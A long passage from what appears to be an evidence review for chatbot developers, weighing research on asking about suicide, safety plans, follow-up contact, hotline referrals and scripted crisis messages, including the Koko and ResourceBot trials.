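The claim that asking also helps people rests largely on a meta-analysis of 18 studies. In *The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide*, Blades, Stritzke and colleagues (2018) found that suicidal thoughts fell slightly, by 0.13 standard deviations, after people took part in research that dealt with suicide. The odds of suicidal behavior were also lower (odds ratio 0.71).

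Neither result is good evidence that asking the question itself helps. According to National Elf Service's *Asking about suicide does not cause harm in fact it may help*, suicidal thoughts fell only in before-after comparisons, and the seven samples with a comparison group (7,398 people) showed no effect. The result on suicide attempts comes from studies with comparison groups, covering 5,261 people. But the largest study in the meta-analysis had 4,133 participants, exactly as many as Aseltine, James and colleagues' *Evaluating the SOS suicide prevention program* (2007). That trial tested a school program that teaches students about depression and suicide, and found fewer attempts about three months later. If this is the same study, it supplied nearly four fifths of the people behind the result on attempts, and the benefit probably came from the teaching.

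Asking about suicide does no measurable harm on average, but there is little evidence that it reduces suicidal thoughts or attempts by itself. The main reason to ask is to find out who needs help, and the question seems to help software do this too. *Assessing the Need for Mental Health Support From Free-Text Responses* describes models that estimate a person's need for support from their written answers. Adding an explicit question about suicide made the models significantly more accurate. Part of this gain comes from the study's design, because the therapists whose judgments the models were meant to match had just assessed the participants' suicidality.

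The wording of a question about self-harm can affect whether a patient discloses it. *Asking about self-harm during risk assessment in psychosocial assessments* examined how emergency department staff asked patients about it. More than half of their closed questions invited the answer "no", as "you're not thinking of hurting yourself, are you?" would. Patients disclosed self-harm in response to 8% of these questions, compared with 65% of those that invited a "yes". Some of this gap must reflect what staff already knew, since someone who has just heard about a patient's plans will phrase the question differently. Even so, a developer choosing a fixed question has no reason to invite a "no". Many of the staff's questions also covered only the present moment or the coming night, so a patient with plans for next week could truthfully answer "no".

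In nearly all of these studies, participants were asked about suicide only once or a few times. A chatbot with a badly designed trigger could ask every few messages. The nearest comparison is research in which people answer questions about suicidal thoughts on their phones several times a day. In *Examination of Acceptability, Feasibility, and Iatrogenic Effects of Ecological Momentary Assessment* (Kivelä, Fiß and colleagues, 2023), 82 people with current suicidal thoughts answered such questions four times a day for three weeks. Their mood ratings showed no change over the study, and 69% described the experience as positive. But 22% thought the questions had worsened their mood, and 18% thought the questions had made their suicidal thoughts worse. People with more severe symptoms were more likely to report these effects.

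Spangenberg, Spahn and colleagues (2026), in *Qualitative content analysis of reactivity effects and feasibility of ecological momentary assessments*, interviewed 16 people from a longer study of this kind. Some said that a prompt had occasionally triggered or intensified suicidal thoughts, though the researchers found no sign that prompts had triggered suicidal actions. Without a comparison group, it is hard to know how many of these thoughts would have occurred without the prompts. Still, these reports are a good reason for a chatbot to ask about suicide when the user gives it reason to and remember the answer, rather than ask again every time a keyword appears.

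### How safety planning works

A safety plan is meant for a later crisis, when the person may find it hard to think clearly. The standard version, by the psychologists Barbara Stanley and Gregory Brown, starts with the person's own warning signs, followed by things they can do alone to cope. It then lists people and places that can take their mind off the crisis, friends or relatives they can ask for help, and professionals or services they can contact. It also covers ways to make their surroundings safer. The helper and the person write the plan together so that it contains coping steps the person is willing to try.

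The best-known evaluation, published by Stanley and colleagues in 2018, compared 1,186 suicidal patients at five emergency departments for US veterans with 454 patients at four similar departments that provided usual care. Patients in the first group made a safety plan and then received at least two phone calls, in which staff checked their risk, revised the plan and encouraged them to attend treatment. Over six months, medical records showed suicidal behavior in 3.0% of the first group and 5.3% of those given usual care (odds ratio 0.56, 95% confidence interval 0.33 to 0.95), or about one fewer patient for every 44 treated. The first group also had about twice the odds of attending an outpatient mental health appointment.

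This study was a cohort comparison, although *Safety Planning for Youth in the Emergency Department Who Have Suicide Risk* calls it a randomized controlled trial. The hospitals may have differed in their patients, their staff or how carefully they recorded suicidal behavior. The study also cannot separate the effects of the plan from those of the phone calls, and it excluded patients who needed to be admitted.

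### Trials and meta-analyses of safety planning

*Safety planning-type interventions for suicide prevention* (Nuij, van Ballegooijen and colleagues, 2021) combined this study with five others, totaling 3,536 adults. During follow-up, 7.2% of the patients who received some form of safety planning attempted or died by suicide, against 13.8% of the comparison patients. The pooled risk for patients who received safety planning was 57% of the comparison patients' risk (relative risk 0.57). Nuij and colleagues estimate that providing safety planning to 16 patients would prevent suicidal behavior in one of them.

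This would be an impressive result for such a brief intervention, but the six studies tested very different things.

| Patients | Design | What the intervention group received | Number compared | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US veterans in emergency departments | Comparison of hospitals, not randomized | Plan and follow-up calls | 1,640 | 6 months |
| Emergency patients in US general hospitals | Comparison of successive periods, not randomized | Extra risk screening, a plan that patients filled in themselves, and follow-up calls | 999 | 12 months |
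| People in Taiwan after a suicide attempt | Randomized, but without data on everyone assigned | Case management and a coping card by mail | 613 | 6 months |
| Swiss patients after a suicide attempt | Randomized | Three sessions, a plan, and letters for two years | 120 | 24 months |
| US soldiers in emergency care | Randomized | One session to write a plan | 97 | 6 months |
| People in Taiwan after a suicide attempt | Randomized | Six weeks of training with a coping card | 67 | 3 months |

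About three quarters of the participants were in the two studies without random assignment. In the intervention group, the largest randomized trial counted only people who had read their card. People who read a card from a suicide prevention service are probably more willing to accept help than those who don't, so this undoes much of the benefit of randomizing. The Swiss program involved far more than a safety plan. Only two small trials, with 164 people in total, tested something close to safety planning alone and analyzed everyone they had randomized.

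In a letter responding to Nuij and colleagues, the psychiatrist House (2022) called them "too sanguine". Not all of the studies clearly defined a suicide attempt, and only one explained how it handled ambiguous acts of self-harm. If staff who know that a patient has a safety plan are less inclined to record an ambiguous act as suicidal, the plan will look more effective than it is. House concluded that little could be concluded except that better studies are needed. That seems a little harsh, since the results tend to favor safety plans, but developers shouldn't quote the 43% reduction as the effect of a safety plan.

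Nuij and colleagues found no significant effect of safety planning on suicidal thoughts, but only three of the trials measured them, with 284 participants in all. Safety planning may help people avoid acting on suicidal thoughts without changing the thoughts themselves, or the trials may have been too small to detect a change.

Newer studies are larger, but they also test several changes at once or rely on records. *Safety Planning for Youth* reports that suicides and suicide-related health visits fell by 43% in a trial that introduced more screening and better safety planning together in eight US emergency departments. Psychiatric News' *Safety Planning for Suicidal Patients in ED Linked to Lower Readmissions* (2024) describes Cullen and colleagues' study of 2,328 patients, in which 18% returned to the emergency department within 30 days at hospitals that routinely made safety plans, compared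 with 22% at other hospitals. The study relied on hospitals' own accounts of their usual practice, and its final analysis included only 130 of the 665 hospitals the researchers had contacted.

In *Is the Veterans Affairs Suicide Prevention in Emergency Department Intervention associated with...*, Dams, Kinnard and colleagues (2025) found that veterans who made a safety plan had 26% lower odds of dying from any cause within a year. Suicide probably accounts for only a minority of these deaths, so preventing suicide alone would be unlikely to reduce the total by so much. The patients who made plans may have been healthier or more willing to look after themselves. They were also no more likely than those without plans to attend mental health care within 30 days, unlike the patients in the 2018 study, who received phone calls as well as a plan.

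The results for young people are less encouraging. *Safety Planning Interventions for Suicide Prevention in Children and Adolescents* (Albaum, Irwin and colleagues, 2025) pooled five studies and found no reduction in suicidal thoughts, attempts or returns to the hospital. But the relative risk for attempts was 1.03, with a confidence interval from 0.12 to 8.88, which is compatible with anything from a very large benefit to a very large harm. Some comparison groups also received parts of a safety plan. The evidence is too weak to show whether safety planning helps young people, so a developer can't assume the adult results hold for teenagers.

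Many hotlines now use safety plans, but few have evaluated them. *Innovations in Crisis Line Interventions* (Castillo, Dela Cruz and colleagues) found 42 studies of practices beyond crisis lines' usual service. Only seven evaluated the practice they described, and just one study supported structured safety planning.

### Follow-up contact after a crisis

Motto and Bostrom published the classic trial of follow-up contact in 2001. Its 843 participants had been hospitalized for depression or suicidal feelings and had not continued treatment. The researchers sent short, friendly letters to a randomly chosen group at least four times a year for five years, and did not contact the others. The letter group had a significantly lower suicide rate for the first two years. The difference then shrank, and by year 14 it was gone. Few other trials in suicide prevention have found an effect on deaths, and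 here the intervention was mostly a few lines of text. However, the letters came from a staff member who had met the patient, and patients could write back.

The World Health Organization's "brief intervention and contact" program is more intensive and has produced larger effects. It gives people an information session after a suicide attempt and then keeps in touch through regular calls or visits. *Strategies to prevent death by suicide* (2017), a meta-analysis of randomized trials, pooled three trials of the program with 2,028 participants and found an odds ratio for suicide of 0.20. No other intervention in the review significantly reduced suicide. Most participants were in low- and middle-income countries, where patients may otherwise get little care after an attempt, so the program would probably add less in a richer health system.

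Phone follow-up has a more mixed record. Noh, Park and Oh (2016), in *Effectiveness of telephone-delivered interventions following suicide attempts*, found no significant reduction in attempts or deaths in three studies of follow-up calls, or in self-harm in two studies of crisis cards, which patients took home so that they could get help after discharge. Crisis cards are probably the closest thing in this literature to a chatbot's hotline box. The two studies don't support using the cards, but they are too few to show that the cards are useless.

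*Challenges in Synthesising the Effects of Synchronous Remote-based Interventions on Suicidal Behaviours* (Comendador, Jiménez-Villamizar and colleagues, 2024), a later and much larger review, was more positive. It covered 26 publications on live remote contact, mostly phone calls, and found lower odds of another attempt (odds ratio 0.75) and of suicide (0.37). The studies varied considerably in what they did and found, and eight of them were not randomized. In 23 of the 26, participants had just left an emergency department after suicidal behavior, and only one study recruited helpline callers.

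Quinlivan and colleagues reviewed 23 earlier reviews in *Psychosocial interventions for self-harm and suicide prevention in liaison psychiatry* (2025). Brief contact that included safety planning and follow-up was the approach most consistently associated with fewer suicide attempts, while findings for purely remote contact were mixed. None of the reviews provided high-certainty evidence. *Suicide prevention in primary health care among socially vulnerable populations* (2026) concluded that safety plans seem to work better with follow-up than alone.

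People who call the Lifeline tend to speak very highly of follow-up calls. For a 2018 paper, Gould and colleagues interviewed 550 callers who had received them, and about 80% said the calls had stopped them from killing themselves. This is meaningful evidence that people welcome the calls, but the figure is far too high as an estimate of deaths prevented. People cannot know what they would otherwise have done, and those who disliked the calls were probably less likely to agree to an interview.

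### Do the results carry over to a chatbot?

A developer who relies on these results assumes that chatbot users resemble the patients in the studies, that the chatbot does what the clinicians did, that the effect does not depend on a human, and that something useful happens afterward. These assumptions hold fairly well for asking about suicide, only partly for safety planning, and hardly at all for follow-up contact.

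Most of the patients in the studies of planning and follow-up had recently attempted suicide or gone to an emergency department because they were suicidal. A chatbot's detector flags a much broader group, including many people in no danger, so the average benefit would be smaller even if the intervention reduced risk by the same proportion. In the studies that Nuij and colleagues pooled, 13.8% of comparison patients went on to suicidal behavior, and the intervention prevented it in about one patient in 16 (relative risk 0.57). If only 1% of flagged users would otherwise attempt suicide, the same relative risk would mean preventing an attempt in about one user in 230. That might still be well worth doing, since a plan costs the developer little, but side effects such as annoying people or driving them away could more easily outweigh the benefit. The studies on asking are a better match for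 chatbot users because they included ordinary students as well as people at high risk.

A model can ask a well-worded question about suicide in much the same form as a survey or a nurse. A safety plan is harder to copy. An inserted box with six blank headings has the same layout as a clinician's plan, but nobody helps the person fill it in or points out, for example, that the only friend listed lives abroad. A trained model could do some of this. Follow-up contact differs most from what a chatbot does, because the service gets in touch first. A chatbot that waits for the user to return isn't following up, and an automatic notification a week later might seem more like an app trying to win back a customer than like concern.

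Nuij and colleagues report that clinicians delivered all the interventions in their meta-analysis face to face. The closest exception is the study in US general hospitals, where patients filled in the plan themselves. Psychiatric News' *Emergency Department Intervention May Reduce Suicide Attempts in At-Risk Patients* (2017) reports that about 20% fewer patients attempted suicide than under usual care. But those patients also received phone calls, so the study cannot isolate the effect of the written plan. A person may stick to a plan partly because someone they respect helped to write it and will ask about it later. Or most of the benefit may come from the plan's content, in which case a chatbot could provide much of it. The existing trials cannot distinguish between these explanations.

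Recent studies of digital tools don't settle this either. *Using a Safety Planning Mobile App to Address Suicidality in Young People* is the protocol for a pilot trial among patients of Irish community mental health services, who already have clinicians. *Impact of Digital Safety Plan Activation on Subsequent Emergency Departments Visits*, a 2025 study of patients after a suicide attempt, did not assign people at random, so those with an active digital plan may have differed from the others in ways that also affected later visits. In *A socially assistive robot to support mental wellbeing in LGBTQ+ young people*, a 2026 trial of a comforting robot for people at risk of self-harm, a trained researcher helped every participant make a safety plan before the robot was involved. A useful test would compare a plan made with a chatbot against the same plan made with a person.

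In a hospital, somebody is responsible for what happens after a patient says "yes" to a question about suicide. Ethics committees had approved all the studies in the meta-analysis by Blades and colleagues, and the National Elf Service points out that the studies probably had safeguards for distressed participants. The finding that asking is safe may therefore depend partly on someone being ready to respond. A safety plan also needs to be available weeks later. A chatbot could save the plan and bring it up again, which a paper plan can't do, but only if the product is built to remember it. Naming a friend in the plan doesn't alert the friend; that would take a separate feature that notifies a contact the user has chosen in advance. A developer who adds a direct question about suicide has to decide how the chatbot will respond to each possible answer, including a "yes" from someone who then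 closes the app.

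## Referrals and pre-written messages

When a user says "yes" to a question about suicide, the usual fixed response is a referral to a hotline. For the referral to work, the person has to notice the number, contact the line, get through and be better off afterward. There is a fair amount of research on people who got through, but much less on how many people get through after software shows them a number.

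"Referral" also means something different in most crisis-line studies. In those studies, a counselor refers someone who has already reached the hotline to a therapist or clinic, while a chatbot usually refers people to the hotline itself. Studies of callers therefore show what might happen if a chatbot user called, but not whether a message on a screen would get them to call.

### Interviews with 437 suicidal callers

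The interviews Gould published in 2025 are probably the best account of what suicidal people think of the Lifeline. At 12 centers chosen to represent the network, counselors asked suicidal callers at the end of the call whether researchers could contact them. Interviewers spoke to 437 of them, an average of 13 days later. Just over half had attempted suicide before, and about as many had been at least somewhat likely to act on their suicidal thoughts when they called.

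Nearly 98% of the callers interviewed said the call had helped, and 88.1% said it had stopped them from killing themselves, at least to some extent. But 40.8% had thought about suicide again by the time of the interview. These results are compatible, since a call can get someone through a crisis without changing what made them suicidal.

Callers also rated their counselors on three scales. These covered connection, such as listening and making the caller feel less alone; working together on the caller's problems; and safety, including judging the caller's risk accurately and exploring reasons for living. Callers also reported whether they and the counselor had made a plan, and whether the counselor had referred them to mental health services, which happened in about half the calls. The table gives the odds ratios for each of these, with "n.s." for those that are not statistically significant.

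| What the caller reported | Suicidal thoughts since the call | Call stopped them from killing themselves "a lot" rather than "a little" | Call helped "a lot" rather than "a little" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection (per point) | 0.76 | 1.64 | 2.09 |
| Problem-solving (per point) | 0.87 | 1.48 | 1.73 |
| Safety work (per point) | 0.87 | 1.45 | 1.55 |
| A plan for staying safe after the call | 0.89 (n.s.) | 1.73 (n.s.) | 1.99 |
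| A plan for a future crisis | 0.86 (n.s.) | 1.79 | 2.28 |
| A mental health referral | 0.90 (n.s.) | 1.08 (n.s.) | 1.07 (n.s.) |

Each ratio for the three scales covers a one-point difference, so the difference between the lowest-rated and highest-rated counselors is larger. The connection scale has four levels because the researchers merged its rarely used low scores. From the bottom level to the top, the odds that a caller said the call helped a lot rise about ninefold (2.09³), and the odds of renewed suicidal thoughts fall by more than half (0.76³ is 0.44). The ratios for referrals compare callers who received a referral with callers who did not.

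The study is too imprecise to show that referrals are useless. The 95% confidence interval for renewed suicidal thoughts runs from 0.60 to 1.35, which is consistent with anything from a substantial benefit to a moderate harm. Counselors also chose whom to refer. If they favored callers in greater danger, as counselors on the veterans' line did, this could have hidden a real benefit. Suicidal thoughts returned in 51.6% of the callers who had been extremely likely to act on them, compared with 27.9% of those who had not been at all likely to. The analysis did not adjust for such differences, because the researchers considered the caller's state to be part of what counselors were trying to change. Two weeks is also a short time to get a first appointment, let alone benefit from it.

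The links for the three scales may instead be too strong, because the same person rated both the counselor and the outcome, as in silent monitoring. Reports of renewed suicidal thoughts are less open to this bias than ratings of helpfulness, and they showed the link too. The outside listeners in the 2007 monitoring study also saw a similar pattern, which is somewhat reassuring.

Like most crisis-line research, the study had no comparison group, so the 88.1% is not an estimate of lives saved. It also left out callers who needed emergency services. Only three callers said the call had made things a little worse, and none said a lot worse, so the researchers could compare only calls that helped a lot with calls that helped a little. The study therefore offers little evidence about what makes a response fail, which a chatbot developer needs to know first.

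Nearly everyone interviewed in the study was glad to have called, so the hotline number seems worth showing. The study gives developers less reason to copy parts of the call. Telling someone where to find treatment is the easiest part to turn into fixed text, but it was the only part in the table with no visible link to any outcome.

### How many people take up a referral

In 2012, Gould, Munfakh and colleagues reported in *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* on interviews with 376 suicidal callers to 16 Lifeline centers. All of the callers had received a referral for mental or behavioral health care. About two weeks after the call, 43.9% had followed through on a referral.

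Whether callers followed through depended heavily on where the counselor referred them. Among suicidal callers, 68.1% of those referred to a provider they were seeing or had seen before followed through, compared with 14.3% of those referred to a new mental health service. Some who didn't follow through found a different service on their own, so about half of the callers with a mental health referral ended up using some service.

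Much of this gap probably reflects who the callers were. Someone already in treatment may have an appointment scheduled regardless of what the counselor suggests. We therefore shouldn't expect a chatbot's message to cause 68% of people to contact their therapist. Still, it makes sense for a chatbot to ask whether the person already has someone they trust before naming a service they have never used. de Beaumont's *How Do Americans Seek Help in Mental Health Crises*, which summarizes a 2025 study, is consistent with this. Most US adults who had been through a mental health crisis in the past year had sought help, but few had used 988 or a mobile crisis team. They mostly went to doctors, therapists and counselors they knew, or to informal and community support.

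When Gould and colleagues asked callers why they had not used a mental health service, more than half said that the problem was not serious enough or that they could handle it without treatment. Among suicidal callers, 41.2% mentioned cost or insurance. Hotlines are free, so referring someone to one avoids the problem of cost or insurance, but it does not address the belief that they don't need treatment.

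It is hard to say whether chatbot users would follow a hotline referral more or less often than these callers followed theirs. Contacting a hotline is much easier than finding a new clinic. But the callers had chosen to phone for help and had just talked to a counselor who knew their situation, while a chatbot user may have wanted only to talk to the chatbot.

Surveys suggest that many people need more than a crisis-line number. *Use Potential Use and Awareness of the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline* (2023) reports on 4,942 US adults surveyed in June 2023, about a year after the 988 number started. 41.8% had heard of 988, and 0.8% had used it for themselves. Only 24.6% said they would be very likely to use it if they or a loved one were in a mental health crisis or suicidal. Telling people the number was still useful, since more than half had not heard of it, but many who know it will not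 want to call.

Even on a suicide helpline's own website, many visitors don't open the contact page. Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024) report in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* that about 3,800 people a month complete an anonymous self-test for suicidal thoughts on the Dutch helpline's site. About 70% have high scores, but fewer than 10% go on to the contact page. These people went to the site because of suicidal thoughts and are one click away from the contact details. Chatbot users who were talking about something else an hour earlier are probably less likely to follow a referral.

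### Stock messages in Dutch crisis chats

Crisis lines use pre-written messages too. Counselors on the Dutch helpline's chat service can insert "macros", standard blocks of text such as a set of coping options or a list of websites. These are similar to the messages a chatbot inserts, except that a counselor decides when to use them.

Salmi, Mérelle and colleagues (2024), in *The Most Effective Interventions for Classification Model Development to Predict Chat Outcomes*, used software to look for messages that distinguish good chats from bad ones. Between August 2021 and January 2023, 6,903 people rated themselves on nine risk factors before and after a chat, as in the helpline's earlier training study. The researchers counted a chat as improved if the person's total score was even slightly better afterward. They then randomly removed some of the improved chats, so that improved and unimproved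 chats each made up about half of the data, and trained a text model to tell them apart.

The best model was right on 68% of the chats it had not seen, compared with about 50% for guessing. To find out what the model relied on, the researchers took the chats where it was confident and correct. They looked at the weight it gave each counselor message and how much its prediction changed when they removed that message. Two psychologists from the helpline then described the most influential messages.

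In chats without improvement, the influential messages came from three kinds of situation:

- **An early end to the chat.** The counselor sent the person elsewhere, for example to a family doctor, another helpline or emergency services, or suggested trying again later. This was the most common situation.
- **Slow replies.** The counselor apologized for a delay and sometimes explained that they were talking to several people at once.
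- **A poor connection.** The counselor used macros, lists of options or links to websites, or did not seem to be listening properly.

In chats where the person improved, counselors more often praised something the person had done or suggested concrete steps that fit the person's situation. They also asked open questions and let the person decide what to do next.

Salmi and colleagues write in their abstract that macros and early endings "had negative effects on help seekers", but their study cannot show this. A counselor may use a macro because the conversation is already stuck and nothing personal has worked. A counselor may end a chat early because the person is in too much danger for a chat, or because they are not suicidal and the service is for people who are. In all of these cases, the chat was likely to end without improvement anyway. Salmi and colleagues acknowledge this possibility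 and give an example from the chats that went well. Counselors in those chats often thanked people for a compliment, but the thanks obviously did not cause the improvement.

The model's accuracy is another reason for caution, since it misjudged nearly a third of the chats. The researchers took their examples only from chats where it was confident and right, which may be unusually clear-cut. A message's content also seems to matter less than its context. One of the most influential messages in the improved chats asked whether the person knew about relaxation exercises, a single idea connected to their panic attacks. One of the most influential messages in the other group was a list of ways to cope that included relaxation exercises.

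The paper says macros can be useful, but it advises counselors to build rapport with personal replies first and to be open about using a macro. When someone would be better helped elsewhere, it recommends that counselors keep acknowledging the person's feelings while guiding them there, so that the referral doesn't seem like a dismissal. This advice is sensible, but the study did not test it. A trial could do so quite easily by randomly varying when the counselor's software makes macros available.

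### Young adults on scripted replies

Interviews give a better idea of how stock messages feel to the people who receive them. For *Experiences and Perceptions of Crisis Text Services*, LaForge, Teo and colleagues (2026) interviewed 39 people in Oregon aged 18 to 25 who had had suicidal thoughts at some point. Twenty-six had used a crisis text service, some more than ten times.

Participants liked texting itself because nobody could overhear them and they had time to think before answering. They disliked the sense that the counselor was following a script, and one compared the conversations to an automated customer-service chatbot. The same complaint could apply to a chatbot that sends scripted messages.

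Several complaints were about referrals and other resources. Some participants felt that counselors had offered resources too soon, when they wanted to vent or feel understood first. One received a resource after explaining that it would not help. Another had contacted a service several times and always got the same breathing exercise. When he asked to skip it because it didn't work for him, the counselor sent it again.

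No participant said a text service had made them more distressed overall, although one recalled feeling slightly worse after using such services as a teenager. Some kept returning to services they didn't find very helpful, and one explained, "I'm just getting whatever help comes to mind first." This modestly supports making a hotline number memorable, even if people find the message dull.

The sample was small and unrepresentative, so the interviews cannot show how common these complaints are or whether generic replies lead to worse outcomes. But they fit the Dutch results. The text model showed that macros often appeared in chats without improvement, and the interviews suggest that at least some people mind them, which the model could not detect.

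### A randomized test on Koko

Researchers have also run trials of automated referrals, which avoid the problem of counselors choosing who gets which message. The best-documented one took place in 2017 on Koko, an online service where users post about stressful situations and other users, not clinicians, reply. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock described the results in *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention* (2019). Morris co-founded Koko.

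The setup resembled a chatbot's crisis policy. Software screened each post for signs of a crisis, and when the result was uncertain, three trained people reviewed the post, usually within a couple of minutes. The software caught 64% of crisis posts, and 90% of the posts it flagged were crisis posts. A bot then messaged the flagged users, asked what was wrong and showed them a list of crisis services suited to their country and problem.

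Everyone in the trial saw this list. Users in the control group then continued as usual. The bot asked users in the treatment group how likely they were to try the services, and only 21.8% answered "very likely". The others saw a menu of common reasons for not using crisis services and could tap on any of them to read a few sentences in reply. The most popular reasons were:

- "I just want to chat" (53.1%)
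- not wanting anyone to call the police (42.5%)
- feeling that their thoughts were too intense (30.7%)
- not trusting professionals (19.7%)
- not having a phone (13.7%)

The reply about the police, for example, explained that crisis lines send emergency services in fewer than 1% of cases. The replies acknowledged each worry rather than dismissing it. The researchers left out one common reason, that the person was not really in danger and could handle things alone. Software could not determine whether this was true, and contradicting it might put people off.

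Koko followed up some hours later to ask whether the person had tried any of the services. Of those who answered, 48.9% in the treatment group said yes, compared with 39.8% in the control group. That is a relative difference of 23%, or about one extra person for every 11 who received the additional step.

However, only 652 of the 1,580 flagged users answered. If none of the others had used a service, the rates would be 20.5% and 16.1%, or one extra person for every 23. The response rate was about the same in both groups, so the comparison is probably fair for those who answered. The lower figures are a better guide to how many people in a whole population would report using a service.

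The outcome is less reliable because "Did you try any of the resources I sent you?" might mean a long call to one user and a glance at a website to another. Of the users who said that the software was wrong and they were not in crisis, 40.7% later reported using a service, as did 47.8% of those who had been posting about someone else. Jaroszewski and colleagues suggest that some of these people had hidden their own crisis, but it is equally possible that many answered "yes" after very little contact. Nobody checked the answers against the crisis lines' records, and the trial did not measure whether anyone was safer.

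It is also unclear which part of the extra step helped. Exploring more of the menu, or a particular reason on it, did not make people more likely to report using a service. Asking "how likely are you to try this?" might have prompted some users to commit themselves. A developer who wants the benefit should therefore copy the whole sequence, including the question, not just the reassurance about the police.

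Every flagged user in the trial got a list of services, so the trial did not compare getting a list with getting none. Its results support improving a referral, but do not show how much the plain referral achieves.

### Social media and search engines

Social media companies use similar prompts on a much larger scale. *Single-Session Interventions Embedded Within Tumblr* describes how the blogging platform matched searches against more than 1,300 keywords, including slang and deliberate misspellings. Users whose searches matched saw an overlay with links to crisis lines and other services, and received a direct message from Koko's bot.

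Platforms adopted such prompts before anyone had studied them much. Cohen, Dobias and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Uptake of Mental Health Crisis Resources*, noted that little research had examined whether young people use the hotlines that platforms automatically show them. They ran a randomized test of a single-session intervention, a short program completed in one sitting, embedded in social media to increase the use of crisis services. Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)*, say that a similar automated intervention also increased the reported use of crisis services, and they appear to mean this trial. If so, a second trial gives the Koko result some support, although it also relied on self-reported use.

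Evidence on search engines' hotline banners is thinner. *Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads* (Onie, Berlinquette and colleagues, 2023) cites a report that such banners had in some instances raised calls to the US hotline by 10%. It also mentions "banner blindness", web users' tendency to ignore anything that looks like a banner.

Their own research tested paid search ads, which appear among the results. In the first study, people in the United States who searched for terms related to suicide saw an ad that led to a page with the national hotline number. Google showed the ad 16,505 times over 16 days in 2019. People clicked on it 664 times and made 101 calls, at an advertising cost of about $13.57 per call. The ad produced about one call for every 163 showings, which is about five times the rate at which ordinary search ads achieve their aim. Onie and colleagues think many of these people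 had also seen Google's hotline banner and scrolled past it. They suggest the ad may have worked better because it explained that the hotline is anonymous and always open. However, Google does not disclose when the banner appears, so some callers may never have seen it.

The second study, in Australia, did assign people at random, but it compared two kinds of website behind the ad. Half of those who clicked saw a general site with personal stories, calming activities and links to services, and the others saw a version tailored to their age group. Tailoring did not increase engagement, which included pressing a "get help" button or just staying for two minutes. Among people who had searched for less explicit terms, such as feeling alone, 23.9% engaged with the general site and 20.3% with the tailored ones. The results did not differ significantly among people who had searched for explicit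 suicidal terms, but only 118 of them clicked. People with experience of suicidal thoughts had helped to design the tailored pages, which suggests that designs still need testing even when people have been asked what they would prefer.

None of these trials compared a hotline message with no message, which would raise much the same ethical problem as turning callers away. *Social Media–Based Professional Intervention vs Resource Provision for Youth With Suicidal Ideation* (Morgiève et al., 2026) is the protocol for a French trial that will compare a referral with stronger support. It assigns young people either to contact with a professional through social media or to information about sources of help. The results should help show how much contact with a professional adds to that information.

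### When to show a hotline message

The Dutch chats and the Oregon interviews both suggest that a counselor should connect with the person before offering a list of services. But LaForge and colleagues cite computational studies of text counseling in which people were more satisfied when counselors spent less of the conversation building rapport and exploring the problem, and more of it on goals and next steps. Their plausible explanation is that good counselors build rapport quickly. If so, the quality of the first few replies matters more than their number.

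A chatbot developer has another reason not to wait, since a user who closes the app before rapport develops will leave without the number. Showing the number early is probably fine as long as it doesn't replace the reply. In the Dutch study, the most common sign of a chat without improvement was a referral that ended the conversation. On Koko, users saw the list of services as soon as the software classified them as high risk, and they could then continue using Koko.

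When the app displays the hotline number in a box, the model can easily use its own message to respond to what the person wrote. When the model is trained to give the referral itself, the referral and the response share one message, and the model has to keep the referral from crowding out the response. A reply with one sentence about the person and five about services has the same problem as the chats that the Oregon participants complained about. No trial has compared an immediate hotline message with one that comes a few replies later, so the timing is largely a matter of judgment.

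### What the message should say

The Koko trial gives the best guidance on wording. More than half of the reluctant users just wanted to chat, and many feared a visit from the police. A phone number alone doesn't address either point. A better message would explain in a sentence or two who answers, that the person can simply talk, and when the service would contact someone else. The last part has to be true for the particular service, because the figure of less than 1% may not hold in another country, and false reassurance could do lasting damage to someone's willingness to ask for help.

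The message should also offer a crisis service that people can reach by typing. Among Koko users in the control group who answered the follow-up question, 14.4% said they had used a crisis text line and 4.6% a suicide hotline. Koko's users were mostly young and, like chatbot users, were already typing, so a phone number alone would probably miss many of them. But some of the Oregon participants preferred a human voice, so the message should include a phone number too.

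A referral can also start from help the person already has. Asking "is there a therapist or doctor you've talked to before?" takes one line, and the answer determines whether the model should suggest contacting that person or explain how to reach someone new.

More persuasive wording could create a problem for crisis lines. If a chatbot used Koko's extra step with 1.2 million users a week, the estimate for ChatGPT in 2025, and got the same gain of 4.4 percentage points, crisis lines would receive more than 50,000 additional contacts a week. 988 received about 22,000 texts a week between July 2022 and December 2024, based on figures from LaForge and colleagues. The gain would almost certainly be smaller in practice, and the contacts would be spread over many countries. But crisis services already have trouble hiring enough counselors, and in the Dutch data, slow replies were also associated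 with chats that brought no improvement. A developer who plans to send many more people to a hotline should warn the hotline first, and probably help fund it.

### How often to repeat it

ResourceBot, which Coppersmith and colleagues built to bring the Koko approach to people's phones, produced the most discouraging result on repetition. For two weeks, 74 adults with recent suicidal thoughts answered up to six short surveys a day. When someone rated their suicidal intent above 1 out of 10, the tool confirmed that they were distressed, offered crisis services, asked what might stop them from using those services and responded to their answer.

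The tool appeared 221 times to 36 people, or about six times each. They opened it and responded 87% of the time, but nobody reported using a crisis service afterward. The most common reasons were that they didn't think it would help, wanted to handle things on their own, or thought it would take too much time or effort.

This contradicts the Koko trial less than it might seem to. The researchers set a low threshold so that enough people would see the tool, and many of those people may not have needed a crisis line at that moment. Every survey also ended with a reminder about the Lifeline and other services, so a participant who completed them all would have seen up to 84 reminders in two weeks. There was no comparison group, so we don't know whether fewer prompts would have worked better. But the result makes it hard to argue that repetition alone will persuade someone who has already declined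 five times.

Repeating a hotline number can be reasonable, because a person may not notice it the first time or may become more suicidal an hour later. A permanent link in the corner of the screen would help someone who missed the number, without interrupting the conversation. The app could show the full message again when the person's risk seems to have risen. A test that awards a point whenever a hotline number appears would reward a chatbot for repeating it in every reply.

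After the first referral, the model could ask whether the person tried the service and what happened. Someone who waited on hold and gave up may need a different service or another way to reach the same one. Someone who got through and felt dismissed may need to talk about that first.

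## Sending emergency services without consent

A referral leaves the next step to the person in distress, but on a small share of calls a counselor asks police or paramedics to go to someone who has not agreed to a visit. This is the most forceful escalation crisis lines use, and the Lifeline requires every center in its network to use it under certain conditions. A developer who wanted a chatbot to do something similar would have to copy the Lifeline's policy or find a substitute for each part of it.

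### The rule, step by step

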